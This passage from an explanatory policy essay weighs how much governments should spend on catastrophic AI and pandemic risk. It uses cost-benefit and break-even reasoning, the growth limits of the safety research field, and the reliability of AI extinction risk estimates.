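Shulman and Thornley want governments to increase this spending, but only up to a limit. Some longtermists (people especially concerned with the distant future) argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, so almost any sacrifice to make it less likely is worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley answer that a democratic government could not sustain such a policy, because it would mean higher taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk. They want governments to pay only for what passes the ordinary cost-benefit test.

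A measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points fails the cost-benefit test, at least if the United States pays for it alone and the cautious values hold. It could pass if several countries shared the cost. Paying researchers to avoid technologies that are only slightly risky would also fail, as would building underground colonies where a few thousand people would wait to rebuild civilisation. Both would help the distant future but do little for people alive now.

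Shulman and Thornley make one exception. If citizens care about the distant future enough to pay for it, a government should count that like any other preference. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the US government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such refuges. The exception would restore some of the weight Jones gives to future people, but only as much as voters choose to pay for.

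The benefit of each added measure also falls as a package grows, because the measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. If safer laboratory practice halves the first chance and early detection halves the second, either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk. Once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point, though it costs the same.

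### How fast can the field grow?

A programme can be worth its cost on paper and still fail because there are too few qualified researchers to do the work.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the world has 2,000 AI safety researchers, each costing $500,000 a year including computing. If their number doubled every two years, which would be fast for any science, there would be 64,000 after ten years, costing $32 billion a year, or about 0.1% of American GDP. Reaching 1% of GDP would take about six more years, and Jones's dangerous period would be over by then.

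Governments have spent far less on AI research than past plans called for. In 2021, a national commission urged the United States to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year, to reach $16 billion by fiscal 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The government spent about $3.3 billion. Even if CAISI's budget doubled every year, the pace the commission wanted for AI research, it would take nearly fifteen years to reach 1% of GDP.

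Many people want to enter some parts of the field. More than 3,700 people applied to the programme from which the Federation of American Scientists chose its autumn 2026 fellows in AI safety, according to its announcement, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But the programme covers many policy subjects, and a good policy analyst cannot quickly learn to find deception inside a neural network.

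The shortage of researchers may ease as AI systems learn to do more of the work. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds some evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. But AI companies already have the largest pool of suitable staff and machines. The paper suggests that if automated research passes a danger threshold, governments should give companies a reason to move resources from their riskiest projects to work that makes further automation safer. That could add capacity faster than a new public programme would, with the companies paying for much of it.

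### What the next million buys

Even with an estimate of the best total, an official would still have to work out how to spend the next million dollars. In PHP's case, a million spent on fixing flaws would probably have done far more good than a million spent on finding them, but both would count towards the same total, whether that was $20 million or $290 billion.

The value of the next million dollars also depends on what others have already funded. Shulman and Thornley thought that less than $100 million a year went towards reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Donors alone may give eighteen times that in 2026. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to existing funding, a common rule of thumb, the next million now does about an eighteenth as much good as it did then. The change would not be visible on Jones's curve, which measures spending in trillions. New problems also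 appear as AI improves, and some have received almost no funding.

Small budgets can be easy to justify without an estimate of the best total. CAISI costs about as much each year as the government would spend to save one life, so it is worth funding if its tests prevent an average of one death, or $10 million of damage from cyberattacks, a year. Britain's AISI costs about twelve times as much, so it would have to prevent about twelve times as much harm. At this scale, the important questions are whether the institute does useful work and whether somebody acts on it, and officials can check both.

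### When the probabilities are invented

A sceptic can object that this reasoning lets anyone justify anything. The world has about 8 billion people. If each life is worth $10 million, a programme with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth $80 billion. Nobody can tell whether the chance is one in a million or one in a trillion, so the result depends on whatever number the applicant chose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in 2009 with a story about a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers his victim a huge reward tomorrow in return for the wallet today, and whenever the victim doubts him, he raises the reward to make up for the doubt.

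The risk estimates used in the AI calculations vary a great deal. In the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that answers to an earlier survey of this kind changed implausibly with small changes in the questions. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of similar events and no accepted theory to base them on.

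Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates need not be accurate, since it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. This holds for extinction, but it leaves a harder question. At $10 million each, all American lives together are worth about $3,400 trillion. A $10 billion programme would therefore break even by removing one part in 10,000 of the risk estimated by the specialists, or one part in about 1,300 of the risk estimated by the superforecasters. The eightfold gap between their estimates hardly matters. The case for the spending depends almost entirely on whether the programme removes some tiny part of the risk or none of it, and no study can detect so small an effect.

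Break-even analysis partly answers the sceptic. It calculates how much a proposal would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost, which anybody can inspect, instead of relying on an invented figure for the benefit. A proposal fails if the required reduction is larger than the whole risk. The method works well for losses in the billions or low trillions. As the loss grows, the required reduction shrinks until every proposal passes, so the method cannot rank proposals that compete for the same money.

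Expected-value reasoning tempts people to ignore small chances of doing harm. If $10 billion of AI research needs only a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe to be worth funding, then an equal chance that it causes one, perhaps by speeding up a race between developers, cancels the benefit. Any estimate has to count both chances. A government that spends nothing is also guessing, because it acts as if the chance of helping were too small to matter.

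Estimates can sometimes use past events instead of guesses, as Shulman and Thornley's do for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has happened about once a century, so the yearly chance is about 1%. Spending $32 billion a year on prevention would pay for itself if it cut that chance by a fifth. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, but there is starting to be one for smaller accidents. If AI incidents cost a country $500 million a year (an invented figure), a programme that prevented a fifth of them would be worth $100 million a year, even ignoring extinction risk. That would justify a much larger CAISI, but not spending anywhere near 1% of GDP.

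Another way round the problem is to prefer measures that would be worth having even if the catastrophe never comes. Fist and colleagues make this one of their five criteria for preparing for automated AI research, along with avoiding new regulators that others could misuse. They propose 23 measures they think qualify, including technologies that help society withstand disruption and better ways for the government to understand AI research. Paying the maintainers of shared software would probably meet the same criterion. Speculative research into controlling superhuman AI mostly would not, because its main benefit depends on a future that sceptics doubt. A government that wants to fund it anyway can start with a sum it can afford to lose and make later payments depend on results that outsiders can check.
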